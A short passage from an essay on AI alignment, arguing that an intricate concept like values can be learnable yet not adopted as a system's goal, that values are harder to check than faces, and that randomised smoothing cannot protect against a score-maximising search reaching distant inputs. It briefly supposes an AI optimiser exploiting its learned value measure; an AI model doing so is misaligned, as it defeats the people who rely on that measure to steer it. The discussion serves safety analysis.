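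Grace's comparison shows that a concept can be intricate and still learnable from examples, but not that a system would adopt the concept as its goal, which is the separate issue raised by the comparison with evolution. Values are also harder to check than faces. Anyone can see that a nose is missing, but people disagree about values, and they may be unable to judge a plan unlike anything they have seen. Randomised smoothing would be little help with such a plan, because its guarantee covers only small changes to a given input, whereas a search for the highest score can reach inputs much further away.
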